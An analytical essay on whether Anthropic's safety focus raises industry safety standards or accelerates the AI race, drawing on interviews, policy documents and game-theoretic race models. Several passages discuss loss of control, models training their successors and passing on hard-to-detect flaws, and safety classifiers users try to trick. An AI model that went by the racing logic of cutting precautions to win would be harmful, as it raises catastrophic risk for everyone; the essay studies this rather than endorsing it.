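Daniela Amodei argued that customers influence developers' safety standards in a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published. Businesses are averse to risk, she said, and none of them wants a model that invents more facts or gives harmful answers. A rival that loses a contract because its model is less dependable has a reason to improve it.

Competition from a safety-focused developer works best at raising rivals' standards for product reliability, because buyers can see it. A law firm can run two models on its own documents and count the mistakes, but it has no comparable way to find out how well each developer protects its model weights.

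Pressure from customers can also make developers less cautious. Daniela Amodei said that safety and sales were fully aligned until recently but now conflict over timing. Developers need longer to understand the risks of a more capable model than customers want to wait. Anthropic's customers wanted Mythos, for example, while the company was restricting access to give people time to patch vulnerable software. A rival that released a comparable model sooner might have won some of those customers, so *r* is negative for a safeguard of this kind.

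### Researchers

AI developers compete hard for researchers, who can judge practices that customers never see. Dario Amodei's favourite example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah worked on it with an early team, and the company published the results even though the work had no commercial use for three or four years. The research attracted recruits, and Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic. He says those companies soon had interpretability teams too.

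In November 2026 he made the claim more general. He said Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of them drawn by some responsible practice, and that "almost without fail" other companies took more interest in the practice once a few candidates had mentioned it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks rivals may overestimate how much recruits care, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values.

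The evidence is Amodei's own account of the success of messages he asked people to send. Other companies may also have taken up interpretability because the research was becoming fruitful. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it can work without people changing jobs. Amodei said when Anthropic published its safety framework, employees at other companies used it to press for something similar.

Researchers probably spread some safeguards more effectively than others. An interpretability team gives them interesting work and requires salaries and some compute from the company. Strict security slows their own work, and delaying a model may cost them money if they own shares. A company can therefore become more attractive to safety researchers without tightening security or delaying models, the changes that would cost it most.

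### Regulators

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, which could then become industry standards or inform laws.

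In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes responsible scaling policies as a testbed for regulation. He helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. If many developers already use a safeguard, legislators can require it more easily, because they know it is feasible and companies have less ground to object. Karnofsky says this never depended on ironclad commitments, since even a practice that companies are free to abandon shows what is possible.

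A working example also makes a bad law less likely. Amodei warned in 2024 that the public would turn against all AI regulation if companies had to hire lawyers and run pointless tests on plainly harmless models. Rules that at least one company has already tried are less likely to cause this backlash.

But regulators also need convincing evidence of danger, and Anthropic concedes that its policy produced less of it than the company had hoped. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models appear before such trials end. The company still sees a partial success in the laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require published safety frameworks.

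Rivals that copy a practice may still oppose a law that requires it. According to Amodei, Google and OpenAI both firmly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill with ideas similar to the RSP's, although both had already adopted their own frameworks. The governor vetoed the bill. Companies prefer voluntary policies to laws partly because they can rewrite the policies themselves.

In a statement to Fortune (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, as David Sacks also did, and said this was not a race to the top. Nvidia has an interest in the matter, since Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips. But a rule that follows the leader's existing practice will usually cost the leader less than anyone else, even if it is a good rule. Amodei answers that the risks are real and that rules should be narrow, aimed at serious dangers and possible to comply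 with.

### Published methods

Publishing a safety method reduces *c* for every developer. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, but it has published much of its safety research. It hoped that useful safety methods would encourage other developers to invest in safety. Some of these methods also improve the product.

For example, Anthropic's classifiers check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers, and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers gave them priority largely because the RSP required models that users could not easily trick into giving such help. Another company can now start from a method that works instead of having to find one itself.

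The research is only part of the work, however. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic also had to build the classifiers into its production systems, keep them cheap and fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure the cloud companies that also serve Claude applied the same rules. This took the cooperation of many people who had other priorities and disagreed about what was dangerous. A rival can read how a classifier works, but it still has to organise all of this itself.

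A rival also has to judge whether the safeguard is worth the effort. Karnofsky is unsure whether protection against these particular misuses deserved the attention it received. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing model weight theft led it to neglect more ordinary security. A company that simply copied Anthropic's priorities would have copied these possible mistakes too.

### Faults that customers notice and risks that they don't

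Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can make AI safer in some ways. He wrote the essay *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (Adler, 2025) when users were complaining that ChatGPT flattered them excessively. OpenAI's chief executive promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive that day. Anthropic's models also had trustworthiness problems, and Adler expected that once one company found a solution, customers would press the other to find one quickly.

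Rare and severe risks produce no such complaints. If the lack of a safeguard creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, there is a 99.5% chance that nothing will have happened after five years. The developer without the safeguard will look as safe to customers as the developer with it, and its product may be cheaper or refuse fewer requests.

Adler argues more broadly that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. The "adoption problem", as he calls it, is getting every relevant developer to adopt sufficient safeguards. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the RSP, which he considers slow for a race. Dubach suggests asking whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities. Meta's 17 months is more than twice the average time Chinese developers have taken to match American capabilities. OpenAI and Google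 DeepMind were much quicker than Meta, but the adoption problem remains unsolved if even one developer is slow.

Anthropic can reply that customers are only one source of pressure, since researchers and regulators care about risks that buyers ignore. Outsiders could also make more safeguards visible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost as much access as an employee, who would check whether a company follows the practices it claims. The evaluators could only report failings, though, so someone else would have to give the company a reason to fix them.

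Adler acknowledges that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top is enough. He wants minimum standards for every developer, which he calls "lifting up the floor", and he worries that Anthropic's slogan makes people forget that such standards are necessary. Amodei largely agrees about the standards. He said in 2024 that nobody should trust AI companies to keep to voluntary plans without outside oversight.

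### The least careful developer

Amodei also acknowledged the hardest problem for his theory, which is that for some dangers it doesn't matter if three out of five companies are safe when the other two are not.

How far this is true depends on the danger. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model with catastrophic results. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If three of them reduce their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls by more than half, to about 4.2%. Further reductions by these three would barely lower the total, because the other two account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

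Deliberate misuse is different because the attacker can choose which model to use. If four developers block help with biological weapons and a fifth offers an equally capable model without that safeguard, the attacker will use the fifth developer's model. The other four developers' safeguards protect people only while their models are more capable than the fifth's. The best closed models have recently led open-weight ones by about four months. That may be long enough to patch important software, but preparing for a new biological weapon would probably take much longer.

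A careless developer can also weaken the others' standards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is available. But if every company reasons this way, the first to release a dangerous model gives all the others an excuse to release equally dangerous ones.

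Imitation can lower standards as well as raise them, because rivals that look to Anthropic for an example can also follow it in dropping commitments. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

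### Safeguards that are too expensive to copy

Anthropic says it put its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place on its own and at a reasonable cost. It doubts it could do the same for the safeguards that much more capable models will need. It cites the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic cannot put these safeguards in place, it cannot use them to set an example for its rivals.

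A developer that slows down alone also risks losing its place to a rival. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down together. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of policies like the RSP, and that it is not good for responsible developers to slow down when others won't. On his account, the race to the top can spread safeguards among developers but shouldn't be expected to make them slow down.

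In September 2026, Amodei called for slower growth in capabilities. He offered embedded evaluators as a first step and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would adopt such evaluators too. That promise is much easier to match than a limit on pace, because evaluators require a developer to give up only some secrecy and staff time, while a developer that slows down could lose its position in the market.

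## The case that a safety-focused competitor speeds up the race

If a careful developer can influence its rivals only from the frontier, it has to improve its models about as fast as they do. Critics say that this speeds up the race for everyone. Their argument could apply even if Anthropic is sincere, because a company that cares about safety can still take customers from its rivals, bring more money into the industry and invent methods that make models more profitable.

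### How worry about AI produced new developers

Concern about AI has led people to found frontier developers more than once. After Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, Elon Musk and Sam Altman feared that one company would control the most powerful AI. In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email later became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and others had founded in December 2015 as a non-profit counterweight to Google.

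Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly about OpenAI. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they left because they feared OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. But several of them had already helped start the race they wanted to make safer.

According to *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, one of Dario Amodei's teams began training AI systems on human feedback in 2017, and he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it. He worked with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, to train larger and larger models. After GPT-2, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver a computer with 10,000 specialised chips, and he wanted to use all of them for one model, when a few dozen chips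 counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Tom Brown, later a co-founder of Anthropic, was the paper's first author. That January, four of Anthropic's seven future founders had helped write a paper on scaling laws, which measured how predictably language models improve with larger training runs. The two papers gave other companies a reason to build larger models and a good idea of how to do it.

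A rough calculation suggests that GPT-3 saved the field about eight months. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion a year later, an elevenfold increase. At that rate, someone would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion around January 2021 instead of May 2020. The true figure could be larger, because other developers were partly following GPT-2 and each increase in size cost far more than the last.

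GPT-3 impressed researchers more than it impressed executives. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models, but that Meta's leaders rejected their researchers' request to do the same. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, proposed pooling the company's compute to train one giant model, but its leaders agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project before ChatGPT showed what such a model was good for.

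All this supports the claim that people with safety motives can speed up the field. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's strategy, because the work took place at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI lost some of the people behind its fast progress. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have improved its models sooner, and it would have had one fewer rival.

### Holding back the first Claude

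Anthropic's best evidence that it tried not to speed up the race is its delay in releasing the first Claude. It had trained the model more than half a year before ChatGPT appeared, and says it held the model back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. It launched Claude in early 2023, after OpenAI had shown the public what a chatbot could do.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back probably mattered. If Claude had caused as much excitement in the summer of 2022 as ChatGPT did later, Google might have declared its "code red" months earlier. Anthropic also gave up the chance to have the first famous chatbot, which was worth a great deal to OpenAI. However, the evidence about Anthropic's motives comes mostly from the company itself. As a small start-up, it may also have lacked the compute to serve millions of people, or doubted that the model was ready.

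The release of ChatGPT then removed most of Anthropic's reason to wait. Once a comparable chatbot was public, releasing Claude would alarm rivals much less, and Anthropic would lose customers by keeping it private. A policy of never starting a race therefore gives little protection once somebody else has started it. Within about a year of Claude's launch, Anthropic had the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

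### A shorter lead for everyone

Another strong competitor shortens the time any developer can expect to stay ahead. Suppose each developer releases a model that takes first place once every six months on average, at random and independently of the others. With three developers, the leader has two rivals and can expect to keep its place for three months. A fourth developer reduces that to two months. An extra month of testing would then use up half the expected lead instead of a third.

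Safety-minded people have often hoped to use a lead to make models safe. OpenAI built GPT-3 quickly, partly to increase its lead. Some of the same people later shortened that lead by founding a competitor.

A close rival can push a developer to move faster, but it also makes a lead shorter and so less valuable. If a rival will overtake a new model in eight weeks whatever its developer does, spending a fortune to release it two weeks early makes less sense. Which effect is stronger depends on what developers expect to gain. For ordinary sales, a brief lead may not justify a frantic effort. If developers think that one of them will soon gain a decisive advantage, a close rival makes every week seem important. In formal models of such races, more competitors usually mean more risk.

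Anthropic's success prompted OpenAI to concentrate on programming tools and business customers. OpenAI may have moved people from other products to do this, so the shift doesn't prove that it sped up overall. But AI developers also use programming agents to automate AI research. By winning customers with such agents, Anthropic gave OpenAI a commercial reason to improve the capability that could speed up progress on all the others.

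### Money, people and respectability

Anthropic's emphasis on safety helped it raise money before it had a product. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on the dangers of AI, led its $124 million first investment round in 2021. He would have been much less likely to fund a developer that ignored those dangers. WGCU notes that the founders raised hundreds of millions of dollars in the company's early days. Without this money, Anthropic might never have reached the frontier.

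Safety does not explain Anthropic's later investment. Its share sale and a private placement in November 2026 together brought in more than $107 billion, including what the founders received for some of their own shares. Buyers such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia already had large AI businesses, and much of their money might otherwise have gone to another developer. So safety probably brought money to AI that it would not otherwise have received when Anthropic was small, and that money made it possible for the company to attract ordinary investors later.

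Anthropic then spends the money on compute. Its commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The world's supply of advanced chips is nearly fixed in the short run, so some of what Anthropic buys would otherwise go to its rivals. Over several years, contracts of this size give suppliers a reason to build more factories, power plants and data centres. The spending may therefore have a smaller immediate effect on the race than one would expect from the total, and a larger effect later.

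Something similar applies to researchers. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, still recommended that talented engineers join Anthropic. An engineer who does so adds to the total number of people building frontier models if she would otherwise have worked at a university or a non-profit, but not if she would have worked at OpenAI or if she works only on safety. Even safety researchers can help a developer move faster, because solving some of a model's problems lets the developer sell it more widely.

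Critics also say that Anthropic makes frontier development respectable. Albergotti reports a debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere but called the company one of the worst offenders at "tractability washing", by which he meant making the safety problem look solvable. He argued that if people who fear AI are building it, it seems acceptable for anybody to build it. His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

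Shapira's argument is hard to test. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg didn't need Anthropic's permission to build large models. Anthropic may have more influence on legislators, who could take its existence as a sign that private companies are handling the problem. But the company also warns about its own technology more strongly than most critics do, and its prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

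Anthropic's warnings about AI did not deter investors. The company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they rose 17% on the first day. Investors may have treated the warnings as legal boilerplate, since every company lists risks when it sells shares, or they may have concluded that a technology powerful enough to be catastrophic would be extremely profitable. A developer's warnings about AI do not seem to reduce the money available to build it.

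### Safety methods that make models more useful

Some safety research speeds up the race because it produces a better product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Amodei's team was testing in 2017. Paul Christiano was the lead author of the paper on it, and Amodei and Brown were co-authors. They wanted to teach an AI system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. For instance, the system learned to do a backflip in a simulation from people's choices between short clips of its attempts. For some tasks, people had to judge less than 1% of what it did.

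People compare two answers from a language model to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of two points gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

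Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more helpful as well as less offensive, because people prefer answers that do what they asked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Safety researchers had developed the method to align AI with human wishes, but it also helped OpenAI create ChatGPT, which set off Google's code red.

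Christiano has since argued that the method had little downside. In support of his view, companies wanted obedient and inoffensive chatbots anyway and would probably have found something similar. Some critics use the same fact against him, saying that the industry would have done this safety work without safety researchers. But if companies would soon have developed the method for commercial reasons, its inventors added little speed as well as little safety. The critics need to show that the method arrived much earlier than it otherwise would have, and that the early start did more for capabilities than for safety.

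Other safety methods have less commercial value. A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons doesn't make the model more useful to customers, and protecting the model's weights doesn't improve its answers. These methods can still contribute to the race indirectly if they make a developer confident enough to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

Profits from a more reliable product also pay for more capable models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. If two thirds of that went to training, research and its own use of Claude, as Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of the year, those uses took about 32 cents. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.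 At that rate, about two cents of each dollar of revenue went to compute for safety research. One week may not be typical, and some safety work depends more on skilled researchers than on compute. Even so, most of the extra compute that a reliable product pays for goes to purposes other than safety.

### How many records Anthropic has set

Anthropic itself has pushed the frontier forward, building about five of the 26 models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between March 2023 and September 2026. The count is approximate because Epoch AI revises its estimates and some records were very narrow. It may also miss models that Anthropic kept from the public, such as Mythos Preview.

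If nothing else had changed, removing those five models would have delayed progress only briefly. Since February 2024 the typical record has lasted about seven weeks, so a rival would usually have reached the same level soon afterwards. The delay would have been short even in the case that seems to support the critics most. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long stay in first place, but OpenAI released an improved model, GPT-4o, less than three months later.

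The critics therefore need evidence beyond Anthropic's records that rivals released their models sooner because Anthropic was close behind or ahead. The index cannot provide this evidence, because it would look the same whether OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o out in response to Claude or had planned the release date a year before.

### Using Claude to build its successors

Anthropic's plans for recursive self-improvement could affect the speed of the race much more than any single record has. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes how its work has changed. Anthropic's engineers wrote the first Claude by hand, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and later used agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train their own successors.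 The company gives no date for it.

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work Claude had led.

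None of these figures measures how much sooner new models arrive. If programming were half of the work of producing a model and became eight times as fast, the whole job would still take about 56% as long as before, because the other half would be no faster. The extra code may also be less valuable than the code engineers used to write by hand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, argues that Anthropic's results show a useful programming tool, and that building machines that can do anything a person can will require new ideas. Even if he is right, the race could still speed up, because better tools let researchers test new ideas sooner.

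Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that models could pass their flaws on to later models, where the flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not close the loop. If he is right, Anthropic considers the most dangerous form of acceleration necessary for its business.

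In June, Anthropic's leaders wrote that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. Fortune described this as urging an industry-wide pause, which is stronger than what they wrote. Scientific American described Anthropic as one of the fastest-moving companies at the frontier. Moving fast is logically consistent with asking for a rule that would slow every developer, but each improvement in models that can build their successors leaves less time to agree on that rule.

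Anthropic can point out that others are also pursuing recursive self-improvement. The Information reports that OpenAI sponsored a conference on the subject, which researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million, and another, Inherent, raised $50 million. Stopping Anthropic's project would therefore not stop the research. But these projects may not be independent. When a leading developer announces that its model writes most of its code, investors learn that the idea is promising and rivals learn that they may be behind.

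### Would rivals have done it anyway?

Anthropic's main reply, that others would have reached the same capabilities soon afterwards, has become more convincing with time. In 2019 few organisations had the money, chips and conviction to train a model like GPT-3, and those that did were slow to follow. By 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all had large budgets and were training their own models, so removing one developer would have changed much less than removing the only team with a plan in 2019.

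If Anthropic's models make little difference to the speed of the race because others would have built them, as the reply claims, then its decision to delay a model may make little difference either. Anthropic can avoid this conclusion by saying that its real influence is on how safely others build, an influence it could lose by falling behind.

Anthropic also says that safety research needs frontier models, because some problems appear only in very capable systems. Some critics answer that Anthropic could stay slightly behind the leaders and compensate with better products, since a somewhat weaker model may be almost as profitable. Anthropic held back its first Claude model and still became one of the leaders. Researchers can also study open-weight models, which recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A model four months behind is probably good enough for many experiments,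 but it is poorly suited to studying a new danger before others encounter it or testing changes to the training of the most capable models.

A developer that loses its customers also loses much of its power to set an example. But a company could use this argument to justify almost any increase in speed, because it can always say that it needs to be a little further ahead. To limit the argument's use, Anthropic would have to say in advance how close to the frontier it needs to be and which safeguards it expects its rivals to adopt in return. According to Observer, Amodei holds that Anthropic's middle course has shown that it is "possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". A critic can accept this and still object that Anthropic's success helped fund a faster race.

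### What would settle the argument

Judging Anthropic's effect on the race requires a guess about what its founders would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. They could have stayed at OpenAI, gone to universities or campaigned against large models, and each choice would have had different effects. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers. If they had campaigned, they might have persuaded some people not to build such models, or nobody might have listened. People who disagree about the company's effect are often imagining different alternatives.

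Comparing release dates doesn't help much to show whether Anthropic has sped up its competitors. When Anthropic and OpenAI release models in the same fortnight, one may have hurried to answer the other, or both may have received the same new chips a few months earlier. Better evidence would come from inside the companies. The evidence that Google reacted to ChatGPT is convincing because reporters learned that managers moved whole teams in response. The critics' case would be much stronger if similar records showed that OpenAI or Google shortened its safety tests or brought forward a training run because of Claude, and weaker if they showed that the companies kept to their planned dates whatever Anthropic did.

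Anthropic could supply some of the evidence itself. It knows how many of its recruits also had offers from other frontier developers and how many would otherwise have left the field or never joined it. If nearly all of them had offers from OpenAI or Google, Anthropic mostly moved talent around within the industry. Chip makers and cloud companies know whether its contracts led them to build extra factories and data centres. Outsiders can also watch how Anthropic's rivals respond to its six-week delay. If those rivals postpone their own models, pressure from Anthropic was probably part of the reason they had been hurrying.

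## The case that competition lowers safety whatever developers promise

Anthropic's defenders and many of its critics agree that one company's choices matter a great deal. A third view puts more weight on the rewards that every developer faces. If the first company to build very powerful AI will gain far more than the others, each company has a reason to spend less time on safety. A careful developer will then tend to fall behind unless it becomes less careful too.

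Economists and philosophers have expressed this argument using game theory. Players choose how careful to be, and the rules determine what each of them gets. The usual way to solve such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, so sensible people can end up in a race that none of them wants.

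### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so more safety lowers the score. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

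The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with carelessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. That rarely changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, a team without precautions always beats a fully careful one.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

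In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and the team gains *e* from being the builder. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain, *se*/μ, equals the cost, 1/*n*. Solving for *s* gives

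*s* = μ/(*en*)

and a chance of disaster of 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because a small cut in safety still brings a team the same benefit but is less likely to hurt it. A team's own carelessness hurts it only when it wins, and it wins less often against four rivals than against one.

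Lower enmity makes the race safer. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, a race between two teams becomes completely safe, and the chance of disaster in a race between five teams falls from 80% to 60%.

### A developer that doesn't mind who wins

Dario Amodei has said that it doesn't matter who wins as long as good practices spread. A team that believed this would have no enmity towards its rivals (*e* = 0). Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their rules can also be applied to one such team facing a single rival with *e* = 1. With μ = 1, the team without enmity does best by being completely safe. Its rival then does best with a safety level of about 0.82, since it doesn't have to beat a careless opponent. The chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% when both teams have *e* = 1. Developers' intentions therefore affect safety in this model, although people often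 cite it to show that they don't.

This result depends on the rival adjusting its behaviour. If the rival's safety level is instead fixed at 0.2 and the team without enmity stays completely safe, that team wins only 2% of races, and the winning AI works as intended 21.6% of the time. The team does better by lowering its own safety to about 0.53, which raises its share of wins to 22% and the chance that the winning AI works as intended to 27.4%.

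Anthropic's case for building frontier models has the same logic. If others will build dangerous AI regardless, a careful developer can reduce the risk by compromising enough to win sometimes. In this example, a team that cares only about avoiding disaster gives up nearly half of its precautions. If it is wrong about its rival, a rival that could have kept its precautions at 0.82 will also drop to about 0.52 in response, and the chance of disaster will rise from 12% to almost 50%.

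A developer also has a motive to believe that its rivals won't adjust, since this belief gives it an excuse to move fast. And most founders of frontier companies have cared who wins. Musk and Altman, for example, would have worried about Google controlling powerful AI even if that AI had worked perfectly.

### Knowing how close the race is

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's, so its AI would work with probability *s* − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is out of reach when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

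*s* = Δ/*e*.

A leader with *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe without falling behind. This supports wanting a careful developer to be far ahead and counts against founding another developer that will be close behind.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. The risk is lowest without this information because neither team knows whether the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to decide it.

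Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify this result with a model of countries racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. In it, competitors who discover they are close also cut safety drastically, but those who discover they are far apart compete less. Overall, the race is less risky when every country knows everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

Frontier developers know a lot about each other's released models, because outsiders test them and publish the scores. The leaders' scores were close in late 2026, so according to these games, developers had the kind of information that makes a race dangerous. They knew much less about each other's unreleased models. Publishing safety practices is different from publishing capabilities, and the games don't imply that developers should keep their safeguards secret.

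The effect of adding a team also depends on what the teams know. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others, so adding teams makes the race safer if skill matters enough. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

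*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the University of Chicago model from the first section, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms enter, firms become more afraid of losing and shift spending towards speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Anthropic's entry only partly fits this case, because it also attracted new money to the industry.

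*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which firms race despite a negative expected value only when there are more than a critical number of them. The danger doesn't stop these firms because a catastrophe would hit everyone, whoever won the race, so it cancels out when a firm compares winning with losing.

Suppose somebody will build the system whatever one firm does. With probability *p*, the system causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses *L*, and otherwise the winner gains *V*. The winner's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*, and a loser's is −*pL*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which doesn't depend on *L*. With *V* = 100, *L* = 1,000 and *p* = 20%, the winner expects to lose 120 and a loser expects to lose 200. Each would therefore rather win than lose, even though both would prefer that nobody built the system. This reasoning fails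 if a firm's own decision to race noticeably raises *p*, because racing then also increases its expected loss from a catastrophe.

More resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. They also make it more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical number, but can make it safer if the number is below. This is plausibly because firms that stand to gain from the technology want to survive long enough to enjoy it, so they spend part of any extra money on safety. Limiting compute could therefore backfire in a race among a few developers. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, since that depends on what developers expect to gain and how likely a catastrophe is.

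In this model, if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. A firm needs less speed to compete with a slow rival, so it can spend more on its own safety. The example with a team that doesn't mind who wins works in a similar way.

But the commitment has to be credible. The first firm could gain by quietly speeding up again once its rivals have slowed down, and if they expect this, they won't slow down. A law, a contract with penalties or outside control of the firm's compute could make a promise credible. A policy that the firm can rewrite whenever it likes is much weaker, even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

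UChicago News reports that the economists also see merit in a government-sponsored AI project that puts safety before speed, because it would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more cautious. Anthropic's founders hoped for something similar from a private company. But a public project could stay slow without losing its funding, whereas Anthropic needs customers and investors and has promised to pay for a great deal of compute.

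### Whether one more competitor makes things worse

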